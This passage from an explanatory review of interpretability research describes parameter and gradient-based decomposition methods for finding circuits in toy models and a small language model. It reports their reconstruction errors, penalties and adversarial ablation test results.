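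On the toy models of superposition, the new method recovered the feature directions almost perfectly, with an average length within about 3% of the original. For the model with 100 functions, the earlier method had split the matrix that writes the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, roughly one for each function. The new method instead produced one 50-dimensional component that covers the whole matrix and is used for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting.

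That correction is a reason for caution, because the first answer looked sensible, with one component per function, and the original researchers accepted it. The stochastic method also split the matrix into about 100 pieces when the penalty on importance was too high. The poor fit to the original outputs revealed that problem, but the same mistake would be harder to notice in a large model, where some error is normal and nobody knows the mechanisms in advance.

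### Using gradients to find circuits

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split up gradients instead of the weights themselves. They take the network's output on one input, compare it with its output on another, and calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the difference:

∇_W D(f(x, W), y)

Here f(x, W) is the output on the first input, y is the output on the second, and D measures how different they are. The method looks for a set of directions in weight space, a few of which can reconstruct the gradient for any pair of inputs. Each direction is a candidate circuit, and a researcher can test it by moving the weights along it. If it is a separate circuit, the output should change much only on inputs that use it.

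This worked well in toy models, including one where circuits shared the same weights. With five features in two dimensions, however, the reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active together. The error fell to 6.4% in a model with more dimensions.

The results on real models were more tentative. Chrisman and colleagues used 100 directions to describe one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. Many of the directions had a clear theme, such as common phrases or the names of characters, but the reconstruction error was 40%. The error was 23% for one layer of an image classifier, although many of those directions were harder to interpret. The method also assumes that small changes to the weights are a good guide to larger ones. They warn that this assumption could fail if a future training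 method packed circuits together more tightly.

### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended parameter decomposition to a complete but small language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed everything except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and added adversarial ablation to stochastic ablation during training. The result has 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which about 205, or 2.1%, matter at a typical position in the text.

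Many of the subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. In the attention layers, they usually span several heads, which supports the suspicion that a single head is often the wrong unit to study. The researchers also used the subcomponents to manually edit the part of the model that predicts emotions.

Keeping only the subcomponents that the method labels as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later. When the method and transcoders were each trained in their usual way, the method needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested both for the same goals, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

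Subcomponents can also be polysemantic. If two unrelated mechanisms write to the same direction, their sum is still a single simple subcomponent:

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

Suppose two mechanisms each matter on 100 tokens, with no tokens in common. Their total importance is 200 whether they are kept in separate subcomponents or merged into one, so a penalty on total importance doesn't favour separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which multiplies each use of a subcomponent by log₂(1 + that subcomponent's total uses). This penalty is lower for separate subcomponents, at 200 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, than for a merged one, at 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. Even with this penalty, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs.

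The hardest test used a search to find the most damaging way to ablate the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, then measured how much the model's output changed. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model for increasingly long searches.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model could still write text that made some sense, but after 160, its predictions had almost nothing in common with the original model's. Some of the subcomponents that the method labels unimportant clearly do not meet its own strict definition of the term.

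Interference could explain part of this failure even if the decomposition is correct. About 9,800 subcomponents are supposed to be unnecessary at a typical position. Suppose each shifts the correct token's logit by 0.001, half of them up and half down. These shifts cancel, but a search that removes only the subcomponents that raise the logit would lower it by almost 5. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness, and the original network may have it too.

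Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable. But a failed test could also mean that the decomposition has missed a real mechanism, and the divergence alone isn't enough to tell whether this or many small accidental effects caused the failure. It would help to check which subcomponents the search removed. A few with large effects would suggest a missing mechanism, while thousands with tiny effects would suggest interference.
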